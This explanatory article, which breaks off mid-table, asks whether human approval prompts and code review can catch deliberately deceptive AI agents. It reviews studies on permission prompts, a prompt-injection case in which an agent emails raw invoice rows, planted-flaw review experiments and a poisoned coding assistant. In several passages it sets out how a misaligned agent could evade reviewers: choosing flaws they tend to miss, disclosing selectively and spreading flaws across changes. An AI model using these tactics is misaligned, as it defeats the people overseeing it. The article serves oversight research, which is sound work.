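# Can human approval catch deliberately deceptive actions by AI agents?

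## What a person approving an agent's actions is asked to detect

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages, whereas a chatbot only writes replies. The term has no settled definition, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly describes an agent as a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal. Because an agent's actions can delete data or send it to the wrong people, many agents stop at certain points and ask a person to approve the next step. That person might be a programmer watching a coding agent, a colleague who reads the agent's code before it is added to a shared project, or someone whose email assistant is about to send a message. Approval is clearly useful against mistakes, but it is much less clear whether it helps against an agent that is trying to look harmless. That depends a good deal on what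 the person can see.

Runtime approval, in which an agent system pauses in the middle of a task for a person's decision, is widespread. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 offered it. That count doesn't show whether people actually give approval. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, and four asked the user for permission at least some of the time. The fifth, ChatGPT's agent mode, controls a remote web browser, and Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for that browser.

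By November 2026, new sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally started in a mode where a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place. Users who want to decide on most actions themselves now have to choose the manual mode.

### From proposal to decision

Suppose Claude Code is in manual mode and the agent wants to run a project's tests. The user sees a box titled "Bash command" (Bash is a program that executes typed commands). It contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the literal command (`npm test`) and a question about whether to proceed. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user can approve the command, approve it and not be asked again about commands of this form, approve it and switch to the automated check, or reject it.

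If the user answers with a plain yes, the command runs. Choosing "Don't ask again" for a command saves a rule that also covers future sessions in the same project, while the same choice for file edits lasts only until the session ends. If the user answers no without giving a reason, the agent stops. If the user types a reason, the agent receives it and keeps working, so it may propose a different action soon after.

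Agents take many actions without asking for approval. Claude Code runs a built-in set of read-only commands without asking. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer. Under the standard settings described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex edits files and runs commands in the project folder without asking, except to edit files elsewhere or use the network.

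The person sees the rest of that work later, as a code change. It is usually shown as a "diff", which lists the lines the agent removed and added. OpenAI advises users to treat these changes like any other pull request (a proposed change that a programmer submits for others to read) by checking the diff and running tests. If the reviewer accepts the code, it becomes part of the project and runs whenever the project does. Otherwise, it goes back for rework. The reviewer may have to read hundreds of lines but doesn't have to decide within seconds, whereas an approval prompt is often one line and the work can't continue until the user answers it.

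Approval prompts show different amounts of information in different products. Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT's connections to outside services, and an agent called Manus in its default settings, asked users to allow an action without giving any context. Other products show the raw command, and a few add an explanation of the risk or a summary that the user can expand. The most detailed prompts, which show diffs or whole plans, appear in the rarer kinds of approval. A user approving a single command, which is the common kind, typically sees one line of text.

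### Mistakes, misaligned agents and hijacked agents

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this difficulty. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only summary totals. Some steps later, the agent asks permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient, the agent is allowed to send email, and the file name is unremarkable. But the file contains the raw invoice rows, which the user had said not to send.

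This can happen in three ways. The agent may have made an honest mistake, such as misreading what "summary" meant. It may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues an aim neither its user nor its developer intended, and sending the rows serves that aim. Or it may be hijacked, meaning that an outsider is steering it. This is what happens in Hossain and colleagues' version, where one of the supplier's notes contained instructions to copy the raw rows and the agent obeyed them.

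Prompt injection is the planting of instructions in a web page, file or message so that an agent that reads them obeys. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical blog post from NIST, the US government's standards institute, defines agent hijacking as a form of prompt injection in which an attacker inserts malicious instructions into data that an agent may take in, causing it to take unintended, harmful actions. A hijacked agent may have nothing of its own to hide. It may follow the planted instructions as openly as it would follow the user's, unless they include an instruction to conceal its actions.

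Designers of permission systems have given less attention to misaligned agents. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed designs and found that all but one assume a benign agent from a benign provider. The exception concerns the company that runs the agent and might see private data. Designers named no threat for six of the designs, and for the rest they mostly named an agent that hallucinates or falls for prompt injection. Yet researchers can already elicit deception by the model itself in tests. *DecepEval* (2026) covers nine frontier models in 28 professional scenarios, comparing neutral versions with versions that add pressure, incentive or opportunity to deceive. How much the models deceived varied a lot with the task and the conditions, and a model that rarely deceived in the neutral versions could do so more often under the added pressure. For someone approving actions, an agent's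 clean record on routine work is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave when it has something to gain.

Deception is harder to catch than error because a deceptive agent chooses what the reviewer sees. Whether an honest mistake is visible is a matter of luck, and often it is, as when the folder is the wrong one or the description does not fit the command. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of harmful actions on average, but nearly always notice some kinds and nearly always miss others. Honest mistakes will fall among all of these kinds, while a deceptive agent with some idea of what reviewers notice will keep to the kinds they miss. The 70% average is then a poor guide to how often reviewers will catch deception.

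An agent can also deceive without saying anything false. The request to send `report.csv` to the auditor, for example, is entirely accurate. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that selective disclosure can change a person's decision even when every disclosed fact is true.

In Claude Code, the surrounding program enforces the permission rules, not the model, and the approval box displays the literal command. A deceptive agent can choose a misleading action, but it should not be able to display one command and run another. That holds only where the software ties the approval to the exact action, and Hossain and colleagues cite work showing that what a user approves can differ from what then runs.

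### Three conditions for a catch

A reviewer can detect a harmful action only if the evidence is on the screen, they look at it, and they understand what it means. Otherwise, they can stop the action only by a lucky refusal. The chances of the three steps multiply, so detection can be unlikely even when each step has a moderate chance of success. As a hypothetical example, if the evidence is on the screen in 80% of cases, reviewers look at it in half of those, and they understand it 70% of the times they look, they detect 28% of harmful actions.

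Hossain and colleagues tested how the approval screen affects what people approve. They showed each of 80 volunteers one of four displays and had them make 12 decisions, half about harmful requests and half about harmless ones. The first group saw a conventional prompt with a short description and approved 55% of the harmful requests. The second group also saw the exact details of the action and approved 43%. The third group saw all of this plus the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps, and approved 32.5%. The fourth group saw the same facts as the third, rearranged so that one sentence stated the consequence (in the invoice case, that the attachment came from the raw rows), and approved 24%.

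So most of the improvement came from showing people the evidence. Whether rearranging it helped further is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the rearranged display could have produced anywhere from 20 percentage points fewer wrong approvals than the log to 4 points more. Even with every relevant fact on display, people still approved about a quarter of the harmful requests.

Users can also miss evidence because they approved a type of command in advance and are no longer shown it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had given standing permission for every command beginning with "python". Python is a general-purpose programming language, so that permission covers almost anything.

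People who delegate a task are mostly not trying to inspect it. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic jobs to do with hijacked agents, and only 24% of those who got a one-time security notice at the start noticed it. The paper describes the user as a manager who has shifted from asking whether something is safe to asking whether it is done. One participant missed the alerts because of being "more focused on solving problems". Attention also tends to decline as approval prompts accumulate, which researchers call approval fatigue.

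Approvers also have to understand what the agent is doing, which is difficult even for professionals. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they handle permission requests. The practitioners understood the agent mainly through what they could observe and review, such as outputs, changes and logs. They were less clear about its decisions, its use of data and its activity behind the scenes. This gap makes deception harder to catch, because a deceptive agent would make sure that whatever people can review looks normal.

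### Counting catches

The catch rate is the share of harmful items that reviewers refuse or report, and the miss rate is the remainder. A false alarm is a refusal or report of an item that was harmless. Here are 100 invented decisions by one reviewer:

| | Refused | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Harmless | 3 | 92 | 95 |
| Total | 4 | 96 | 100 |

The reviewer caught 1 of the 5 harmful items, a catch rate of 20% and a miss rate of 80%, and raised false alarms on 3 of the 95 harmless items, about 3%. The approval rate of 96% is nearly useless as a measure of safety. It would have been the same if all four refusals had been of harmful items, but the catch rate would have been 80%. Overall accuracy is no better as a measure, because this reviewer decided 93 cases correctly, while someone who approved everything unread would have decided 95 correctly without catching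 any harmful items.

Real agent traffic is at least this lopsided. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 went to an automated check, which approved 713 and refused 7. This 99% approval rate could mean that nearly all the requests were fine or that the check hardly works. The team therefore measured the catch rate separately, using synthetic cases because OpenAI's own traffic had too few dangerous actions to test on. The check refused 90% of the cases in which an agent went beyond its task in a harmful way, and 99% of the prompt injection cases in three main categories of attack.

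A catch rate also has to be judged alongside the false alarm rate, since refusing every request would catch every harmful one. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the catch rate rose from 45% with the conventional prompt to 76% with the rearranged display, but false alarms also rose, from 8% to 14% of harmless requests. If people with the rearranged display's rates reviewed the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot, and seven of those were harmful, they would stop about five of the seven, along with roughly 100 harmless requests. Few people would tolerate that many false alarms for long, and the natural way to avoid them is to start approving more requests.

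### Planted flaws as a stand-in for deceit

Calculating a catch rate requires knowing which items were harmful. In ordinary use nobody knows this, because a deception that worked perfectly leaves no record that the reviewer missed it. Experimenters therefore supply the harmful items themselves. Studies of code review use a planted flaw, which is a defect inserted to see whether reviewers find it, and studies of agents use a planted dangerous command or malicious instruction. The experimenters know the right answer in advance and can show the same item to many people without anyone getting hurt.

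Experiments with planted flaws lack an adversary who can respond to the reviewer. The flaw is chosen before the review begins, so nobody can tailor it to the reviewer's habits, hold it back for a busy afternoon, or defend it with a plausible explanation when asked about it. Li and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study, in which the attacks were set in advance and did not adapt to the person. The share of harmful requests in such experiments is also often unrealistic. Half of the requests in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues were harmful, and people who often see harmful requests probably stay more alert than people who see one a month.

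Both of these push measured catch rates above what reviewers would achieve against a deliberate deceiver, but other factors push the rates down. Volunteers in a study have less to lose than someone guarding their own files, some experimenters choose flaws because they are hard to see, and a real misaligned agent might be clumsy. So a catch rate from a planted flaw measures how well people find a hidden problem when nobody is working to keep it hidden, and reviewers could do better than that against a real agent.

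## Code review: how many developers find a planted security flaw

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021), 146 developers reviewed a short piece of code that contained a security flaw, and 80 did not report it. The researchers had said only that they were looking for ways to improve code review. Code review should be a fairly easy setting in which to catch something harmful, because the reviewer sees the whole change and can take their time.

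### One change, two possible flaws

The code was about 140 lines of Java that added a feature for managing employees' holidays to a program. Participants read it on a web page that imitated a popular review tool and commented on anything they thought was wrong. Of the participants, 105 had at least three years of professional experience, and 64% reviewed code every day.

Each participant received one of two versions at random. Both versions use something that a user sends in without checking it first.

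In the version that 80 people received, the program builds a database query by pasting an employee ID directly into the query's text. Someone who sends a fragment of SQL, the query language, instead of an ID can change what the query does and access records they shouldn't see. This flaw, called SQL injection, is a standard textbook example.

The other 66 received a version in which the program accepts a whole number without checking that it is in a sensible range, so a user can benefit by entering a negative one. For example, if a holiday system subtracts the days someone requests from their allowance, a request for minus five days would add five days to the allowance.

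Of the 80 people with the SQL injection version, 52 found the flaw, a catch rate of 65%. Of the 66 with the unchecked number, 14 found it, which is 21%. (The paper's text says 18% at one point, but the counts in its table give 21%.)

Braz and colleagues report that developers were "seven times more likely" to detect SQL injection than the unchecked number. That figure is an odds ratio. The odds of finding a flaw are the number of people who found it divided by the number who didn't, so they were 52/28, or 1.86, for SQL injection and 14/52, or 0.27, for the unchecked number. Dividing 1.86 by 0.27 gives about 7. The catch rate for SQL injection was about three times as high as for the unchecked number.

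The gap most likely exists because developers recognise SQL injection on sight. When Braz and colleagues asked people how they had found it, the most common answers were that it is easy to notice and that they had met it before. One wrote, "whenever I see an SQL statement, I consider the possibility of injection". The line with the unchecked number looks like any other line that uses a number, so the reviewer has to ask what would happen if the number were negative. People who caught this flaw tended to credit a habit, such as always checking what users can send in.

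There was only one example of each flaw, so part of the gap could come from where the two flaws were in the code. With 66 people, the 21% is also compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 13% to 33%, though even 33% is far below the result for SQL injection.

### What a warning changed

After the first review, the experimenters told all participants that the study was about security and that the code they had just read contained a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. The experimenters didn't say what kind of vulnerability it was or where it was. Participants who thought they had missed it could look again.

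| | SQL injection | Unchecked number |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it only after the warning | 13 | 7 |
| Found it in either review | 65 (81%) | 21 (32%) |
| Never found it | 15 | 45 |

After the warning, 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection flaw found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number did. In total, 60 of the 146 participants never found the flaw planted in the code they reviewed.

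A reviewer can miss a flaw by not looking for security problems, or by looking and not recognising one. A warning can only help with the first. Nearly half of the people who missed the SQL injection evidently knew enough to find it but had been thinking about something else. "At first I was looking mainly for good programming practices", one participant explained. But most people who missed the unchecked number still couldn't find it when they knew there was a flaw in the code.

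That may overstate the difficulty a little, because the second review was optional and some people probably didn't try very hard. When the 45 gave their reasons, they mentioned a lack of attention more often than a lack of knowledge. Eight of the reasons were that the reviewer had mistaken an ordinary bug in the code, unrelated to security, for the vulnerability. Braz and colleagues checked whether this bug had distracted reviewers in general and found no evidence that it had.

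The warning in this experiment was always true because all the code under review contained a vulnerability. We therefore can't tell from the results how many people, once warned, would have reported a vulnerability in clean code. If a company attached the same warning to every code change, the warning would be wrong most of the time, and reviewers would presumably come to ignore it.

### Which reviewers did better

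Braz and colleagues also used a statistical model to see which factors were associated with finding the flaw in the first review, holding the others constant. The type of flaw made a difference. Developers were also more likely to find the flaw if they said they actively considered vulnerabilities when writing their own code, and if they had reviewed code more often in the past year. Years of professional experience, security courses, and having a job that included looking for vulnerabilities made no clear difference.

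I wouldn't read this as evidence that training is useless.

The model included about two dozen traits but had data from only 146 people, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. In simpler tests, people who had taken security courses or kept up with security news were more likely to find the SQL injection. But among people who missed their flaw the first time, no personal trait clearly predicted who would find it after the warning.

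The useful habit of considering vulnerabilities was also self-reported, after participants had learned what the study was about. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (Braz and Bacchelli, 2022) gives a reason to distrust such reports. Its survey first asked 182 practitioners what kinds of issues they focus on when reviewing code, and nine mentioned security. Once the survey had raised the subject, 111 said they always consider it.

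### Asking for security from the start

If many reviewers miss flaws because they are thinking about something else, the simplest remedy is to tell them what to focus on. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 150 new participants and a new 160-line piece of Java code that registers users for a web service. The instructions told participants to assume that the code had passed all its tests. Agent-written code with silent defects has also passed its tests when it reaches a reviewer.

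This time every developer reviewed code with the same two flaws. When a certain database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password into a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method of scrambling data that attackers can now break. One group received no special instructions. The other three learned that the researchers were interested in security issues, and two of those groups also had to work through a checklist.

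| What reviewers received | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The instruction tripled the share of developers who found at least one of the flaws, from 8 of 33 (24%) without it to 84 of 117 (72%) with it. The paper describes this as an eightfold increase, but that figure is another odds ratio. Without the instruction, the only person to notice the logged password worked at a bank that sends its staff warning emails about exactly this mistake.

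Finding one flaw is easier than finding both. Only 43 of the 117 people who were looking for security issues did that, or 37%.

The checklists produced no measurable improvement, even though both included items on the two flaws and the shorter one left out everything irrelevant to the code. Of the 76 people with a checklist, 41 missed the logged password. Some of them hadn't paid the checklist much attention, and others didn't know enough to answer its questions. One participant, for example, had thought MD5 was a good choice. With around 40 people in each group, a small benefit could have gone undetected, but probably not a large one.

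A direct request also helped in another experiment. In *Code Reviewing as Methodology for Online Security Studies with Developers*, Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues gave freelancers insecure code for storing passwords and prompted half of them to think about security. The prompt significantly raised awareness of security, though almost half of the participants still wanted to release the code. *Influences of developers perspectives on their engagement with security in code* reports an experiment with a subtler approach, in which priming 124 freelance developers to think of themselves in terms of one of three identities did not significantly change their reviews.

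Reviewers who look for security problems can still miss them. In 2013, Edmundson and colleagues studied security-focused manual reviews of web applications with SQL injection flaws. According to Braz and colleagues, the reviews were relatively ineffective, and Edmundson's team warned that manual review could be impractical because finding a vulnerability takes several people.

At the 2021 catch rates, if three reviewers were picked at random and worked separately, there would be a 96% chance that at least one would catch the SQL injection. It would take ten reviewers to raise the chance of catching the unchecked number above 90%. Real teams would probably need more, since colleagues tend to have similar training and may rely on each other to have looked properly.

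### Refusals for the wrong reason

*Defying the Odds* (Andreina, Giesen and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test with more flaws. The 35 participants were developers for Solana, a blockchain on which programs can hold and transfer money. Each earned $50 for reviewing a small marketplace program, split into three files of 60 to 140 lines. The request again did not mention security. Each file contained a common type of vulnerability, as well as untidy code such as meaningless variable names.

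Seven of the 35 participants found at least one vulnerability, and nobody found them all. One file failed to check that the owner of an account had signed a transaction. Although 25 participants felt confident about explaining and addressing that type of flaw, only four found it. The number of vulnerabilities people found was not linked to their experience of reviewing Solana programs.

Andreina and colleagues also asked participants whether each of the three files was fit for release. Participants said no in 32 of 105 decisions, a catch rate of 30% if every refusal counts. But only nine of those refusals came from someone who had found the vulnerability in that file. The other 23 may not keep the vulnerability out for long. If the reviewer's complaint is about variable names, for example, the author can rename the variables and resubmit the file with the vulnerability still in it.

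Despite these results, when Andreina and colleagues searched all 6,324 Solana programs then in use for one of the three types of flaw, they found it in just 14. They attribute much of this to Anchor, a toolkit that performs some of the security checks automatically and that developers used for more than 88% of the programs. The low number therefore doesn't show that reviewers are good at finding flaws. Nor does it show that Anchor would stop an author who wanted to leave a check out, since here it mostly helped people who might have forgotten one.

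### When an AI wrote the code

In the experiments so far, people wrote the flawed code. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 sessions in which developers worked with AI coding assistants, and the security problems were in code the assistants wrote. Two participants caught problems that nobody had pointed out to them. One immediately saw that the code for updating a profile accepted any user ID sent with the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the assistant about further security concerns, and it named one the participant hadn't considered. The remaining 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.

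Asking the assistant is a sensible way to find honest mistakes. It is much less useful against a misaligned agent, because the agent answering the question would be the one that wrote the flaw.

*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese et al., 2026) offers weak evidence on whether general suspicion of AI-written code would make reviewers more careful. In the study, 125 people, mostly Master's students, chose between two fixes for a vulnerability and were then told that a human had written one and an AI the other, although AI models had written both. Some participants switched to the supposedly human fix, but most took no account of the supposed author. The study tested preference, not detection, but it gives little reason to expect that an "AI-written" label would make reviewers much more vigilant.

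### From a planted flaw to a deceptive one

Braz and colleagues based the flaws in their 2021 experiment on examples from a public catalogue of software weaknesses and did not disguise them. But the participants were volunteers who had never seen the program before, and their reward was a $5 donation to charity, so they probably did worse than they would at work. Braz and colleagues acknowledge that developers may pay closer attention to their own projects.

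Other features made the task easier than real review. The change was short, and agents often produce much longer ones. The researchers also excluded people who skipped or skimmed the review. That makes sense in a study of what developers can detect, but some real reviewers skim, and the published catch rates leave them out.

The gap between the catch rates for the two flaws is probably more informative about deceit than either rate alone. Reviewers caught 45% of the flaws overall in the first review, but an agent that planted only the kind they tend to miss would face a catch rate closer to 21%. It would need to know which kind that was, but it could have learned this from published studies like this one.

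Catching a flaw is also different from catching a deception. Developers often introduce SQL injection flaws by accident, so a reviewer who finds one will normally ask for a correction without suspecting deception. The agent loses very little and can try again in a later change. Suppose it put one such flaw into each of three changes, and reviewers had a 65% chance of catching each one. If the reviews were independent and nobody became suspicious, the chance of at least one flaw getting through would be about 73%.

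## A coding assistant altered to suggest insecure code

In the code review experiments, people judged code that somebody else had finished, but developers also use code from AI tools while writing their own. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a model to suggest insecure code, built it into a coding assistant and gave the assistant to professional developers without telling them about the training. Most of the developers who could ask it for whole pieces of code used the insecure code it gave them.

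### The experiment

The 30 participants came from three software companies and had ten years of programming experience on average. Twelve worked mainly in cybersecurity. Oh and colleagues divided the participants into three groups of ten, with four security specialists in each. One group had a code generation tool, which wrote code from a description in English. Another had a code completion tool, which suggested how to continue the line a developer was typing. The third group had no AI tool and mostly worked from examples on the web.

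Everyone did the same three short tasks in Python: encrypting users' social security numbers, fetching student records from a database, and looking up the internet address of a domain name. The altered assistant's suggestions contained four flaws. For encryption, it suggested a fixed key, which anyone who sees the code can copy, and a mode with well-known weaknesses. Its database query was open to SQL injection, and its address lookup was open to a similar attack, in which someone enters a system command along with the domain name and the computer runs it.

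The researchers asked the developers to imagine they were building a real application that had to store social security numbers securely. They didn't tell the developers that the study was about insecure suggestions.

### What the developers accepted

In the code generation group, 70% to 90% of the developers accepted the insecure suggestion, depending on the flaw. The table shows how many developers in each group had each flaw in their code and, in brackets, how many took it from the assistant. One developer without a tool didn't complete the encryption task.

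| Flaw | Code generation | Code completion | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 10 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (4) | 4 of 9 |
| Weak encryption mode | 8 of 10 (8) | 3 of 10 (3) | 1 of 9 |
| Insecure database query | 9 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 |
| Insecure system command | 7 of 10 (7) | 5 of 10 (3) | 2 of 10 |

The groups are small, so a result of 7 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%. The paper's significance test for the difference between the two tools also treats the 80 decisions as independent, although only 20 people made them, so it overstates the certainty. But the difference is still clear if we count people instead of decisions. Seven of the ten developers with the generation tool accepted all four insecure suggestions, and nobody with the completion tool did.

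Developers in the generation group typically typed a short request, skimmed the code that came back and ran it. If the output was what they expected, they submitted it. Four of them weren't confident that they understood their own code. Running a program normally is a poor check for flaws like these, because an insecure database query still returns the right student records.

If every rejected suggestion counts as a catch, the generation group's catch rate was 7 in 40, or about 18%. That figure is too high, because some of the rejections had nothing to do with security.

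### How much of this was the assistant's fault

Nine of the ten developers without an AI tool wrote an insecure database query, the same number as in the generation group, so there is no sign that the altered assistant did any harm for this flaw. It probably did a lot of harm for the other three. Across all four flaws, the generation group's code was insecure in 34 of 40 cases (85%), compared with 16 of 38 (42%) for the group without a tool.

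The database result is odd, because SQL injection is the flaw code reviewers recognise most easily. The developers were also most confident about this task, since they regularly used database queries at work. They may well have been able to spot the flaw in someone else's code, but here they were trying to get a program to run.

The no-tool group's better performance on the other tasks also doesn't seem to come from vigilance. Four of its developers found the same web page on encryption, which happened to give a secure example. Eight avoided the insecure system command because they used a function whose default setting is safe, and they never considered the setting. Oh and colleagues credit one developer with the group's only secure database query, but that developer said it happened unintentionally while fixing errors.

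So developers in all three groups borrowed code, and the source of that code mattered most. This also explains why the completion tool did less damage. Most people in that group began by searching the web, and they often had a working example before the tool suggested anything. The generation tool gave its users a starting point, so most of them never looked for another.

### Security specialists and other developers

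The paper lists what each developer did but gives no totals for the twelve security specialists, so the figures below are a tally from its results table. Each specialist contributes up to four decisions.

| | Specialists | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Code generation: accepted the insecure suggestion | 11 of 16 | 22 of 24 |
| Code completion: accepted the insecure suggestion | 9 of 16 | 4 of 24 |
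| No tool: wrote the flaw unaided | 9 of 16 | 7 of 22 |

With the generation tool, the specialists accepted 69% of the insecure suggestions and the others accepted 92%. But the specialists' 16 decisions came from only four people, two of whom made all five rejections.

One of those two was thinking about security. This developer made the database query safe, filtered out special characters before running the system command, and tried to generate a random encryption key, but ran short of time and used the assistant's fixed one. The other was unsure whether the tool worked and said they would have been happy to use its code if they had known it did. They rejected the assistant's fixed key but wrote an insecure one of their own.

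The specialists did worse than the others both with the completion tool and without a tool. One specialist had already chosen a secure encryption mode when the program produced an unrelated error. While working on that error, they accepted the weak mode the assistant suggested and then its fixed key, trusting the tool to "sort me out with a key of the perfect length".

In interviews afterwards, most specialists knew about the general security problems the tasks raised, but most were unfamiliar with secure cryptographic practice. They also said that, with limited time, they had concentrated on making the program work. Oh and colleagues conclude that security experts are "not necessarily better" at handling an altered assistant. The sample is too small to show whether they are better, worse or the same, but the study suggests that people who know about security don't reliably apply that knowledge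 when nobody has asked them to.

A larger experiment had a similar result, though it used ordinary assistants. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, asked 159 freelance developers to build part of a web application and to pay attention to security. Some used Google's Gemini and others had no AI tool. Among the 138 whose programs worked, the average security score out of 5 was 1.95 for those with security experience and 2.20 for those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. About five more years of general programming experience did raise the odds of passing a security check, by 23% according to the paper's table (its text also gives 43%).

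"Security experience" was defined broadly enough here to include anyone who had taken a course. The experiment also measured how securely people write code, which is not quite the same as noticing a bad suggestion. Jost and colleagues cite some evidence on the other side, an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with security experience were less likely to trust an assistant's output and copy it.

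How people rate their own expertise is a particularly poor guide. Oh and colleagues also ran an online survey of 238 people, most of them students, in which 194 said they had some experience in computer security. The survey showed them two pieces of code, each with a flaw, and only 20 of the 238 found both flaws. A company deciding who should check an agent's code would probably learn more from a short test like this than from job titles.

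### Would a warning have helped?

Few people in 2023 seem to have known about this kind of tampering. Oh and colleagues emailed their survey participants a follow-up question, asking whether they knew of poisoning attacks, which corrupt a model through its training. Of those who answered, 91.9% did not. The paper doesn't report how many people answered, and the percentage may well be lower now.

The survey participants did have doubts about AI-written code. Only 12% said they often trusted code generation tools, compared with 51% who trusted code completion tools often or always. But their doubts were mostly about whether the code would work, and doubts of that kind disappear once the code runs. Only three people mentioned security as a factor in their trust.

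*Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior* (Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini, 2025) describes a later experiment of the same type, in which 76 freelancers were recruited to write code for storing passwords. Most had an assistant manipulated to recommend MD5, the outdated method from the checklist experiment. Warnings about insecure AI suggestions, security reminders and official guidelines all improved awareness. Yet 32% of those who received a warning still accepted a weak suggestion, mistakenly and often confidently believing it was secure.

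It is also hard to argue that developers should stop relying on assistants. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) gave 80 freelancers a similar password task and let them choose their own, unaltered tools. An explicit instruction to store passwords securely improved the results, and people told both to use AI and to consider security did better than people who used no AI. Relying on an unaltered assistant can therefore be the right decision, and a developer who has learned this from experience will carry the same habit over to an altered one.

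The specialist who fixed the database query got better code from the altered assistant by repeatedly asking for a more secure version. This worked because the model had only learned to suggest certain insecure code and, unlike a misaligned agent, had no further goal to protect.

Ordinary assistants also produce a lot of insecure code, which makes an altered one harder to notice. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) told 44 professional developers that security would count, then had them do one task with GitHub Copilot and another without AI. No solution to either task was fully secure. Afterwards, only one of the 22 developers who used Copilot on the simpler task said their solution was insecure, as did two of the 22 who used it on the harder task.

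### From a few lines to a whole feature

The 2023 experiment used tools from an earlier stage of AI programming. The developer asked for a few lines, saw them immediately and put them into their own short program. A coding agent takes on an entire job, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and, as *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) describes it, keeps working until it considers the task complete. The person then has to judge a large change they didn't watch being made.

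Developers find it difficult to review code written by agents. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 69% agreed that reading line by line can't keep up with the code agents produce. In the same survey, 55% found large or multi-file changes hard to review, and 51% had trouble spotting problems in plausible-looking code. Only about half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code.

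An agent can also take actions that may leave no trace in the code, so reviewing the code alone can miss them. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the careful code reviewers said they often approved at least one type of agent action without looking at it closely. The developers were estimating their own behaviour, so the true share could be higher.

Some changes may get no human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular software projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review of any kind, and 84% had no recorded human participation. People may have read some of these changes without leaving a comment, so the real amount of human review is unknown.

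All this makes it risky to apply the 70% to 90% acceptance rates directly to today's agents. Current models are far more capable, and a finished pull request gives someone an occasion to stop and check, which the developers in 2023 didn't have. But it is still common to check code the way those developers did. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of software agents, 12 of them at Microsoft. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit", they said. Others checked the agent's plan instead of its code, or skimmed its summary of its work. Several relied on test results, which are much quicker to read than the code.

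## Reviewing an agent's work when the tests pass

A software test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer, so passing tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to include. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) examined whether people look further when an agent's code passes its tests in *Looks Fine to Me*. In 71 tasks, the code passed its tests but contained a planted flaw. Participants found and fixed the flaw in 28 of them (39%), even though the experimenters had told them the tests covered only basic functions.

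### The experiment

The 36 participants were between 19 and 35 years old, and most rated their Python skills as intermediate. Each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task. For another, it failed the tests, and a comment explained what was wrong. For the third, it had a silent defect, a planted flaw that the visible tests don't catch. The order varied from person to person.

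Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, and ask the agent questions. They moved on once the tests passed and they were satisfied. After the first round, the experimenters showed them how their three solutions had performed.

Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). The 36th task in the second round had no usable result.

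### A refund that the code ignored

One task was to calculate what each member of a club owed, given a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's code correctly ignored cancelled charges, but it also ignored refunds, which it should have subtracted.

Suppose a member was charged $50 and then received a $50 refund. The member owes nothing, but the agent's code gives a total of $50. A reviewer who tries this example will see the problem at once, but other reasonable checks can miss it. The example supplied with the task may well give the right total, and a test with a cancelled charge does too, because the code handles cancellations correctly. To find the flaw, a reviewer has to think to test a refund or notice the mistake while reading the code.

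Nine of the 12 people who had this defect resolved it, which made it the easiest of the six.

| Task | Silent defect | Resolved | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
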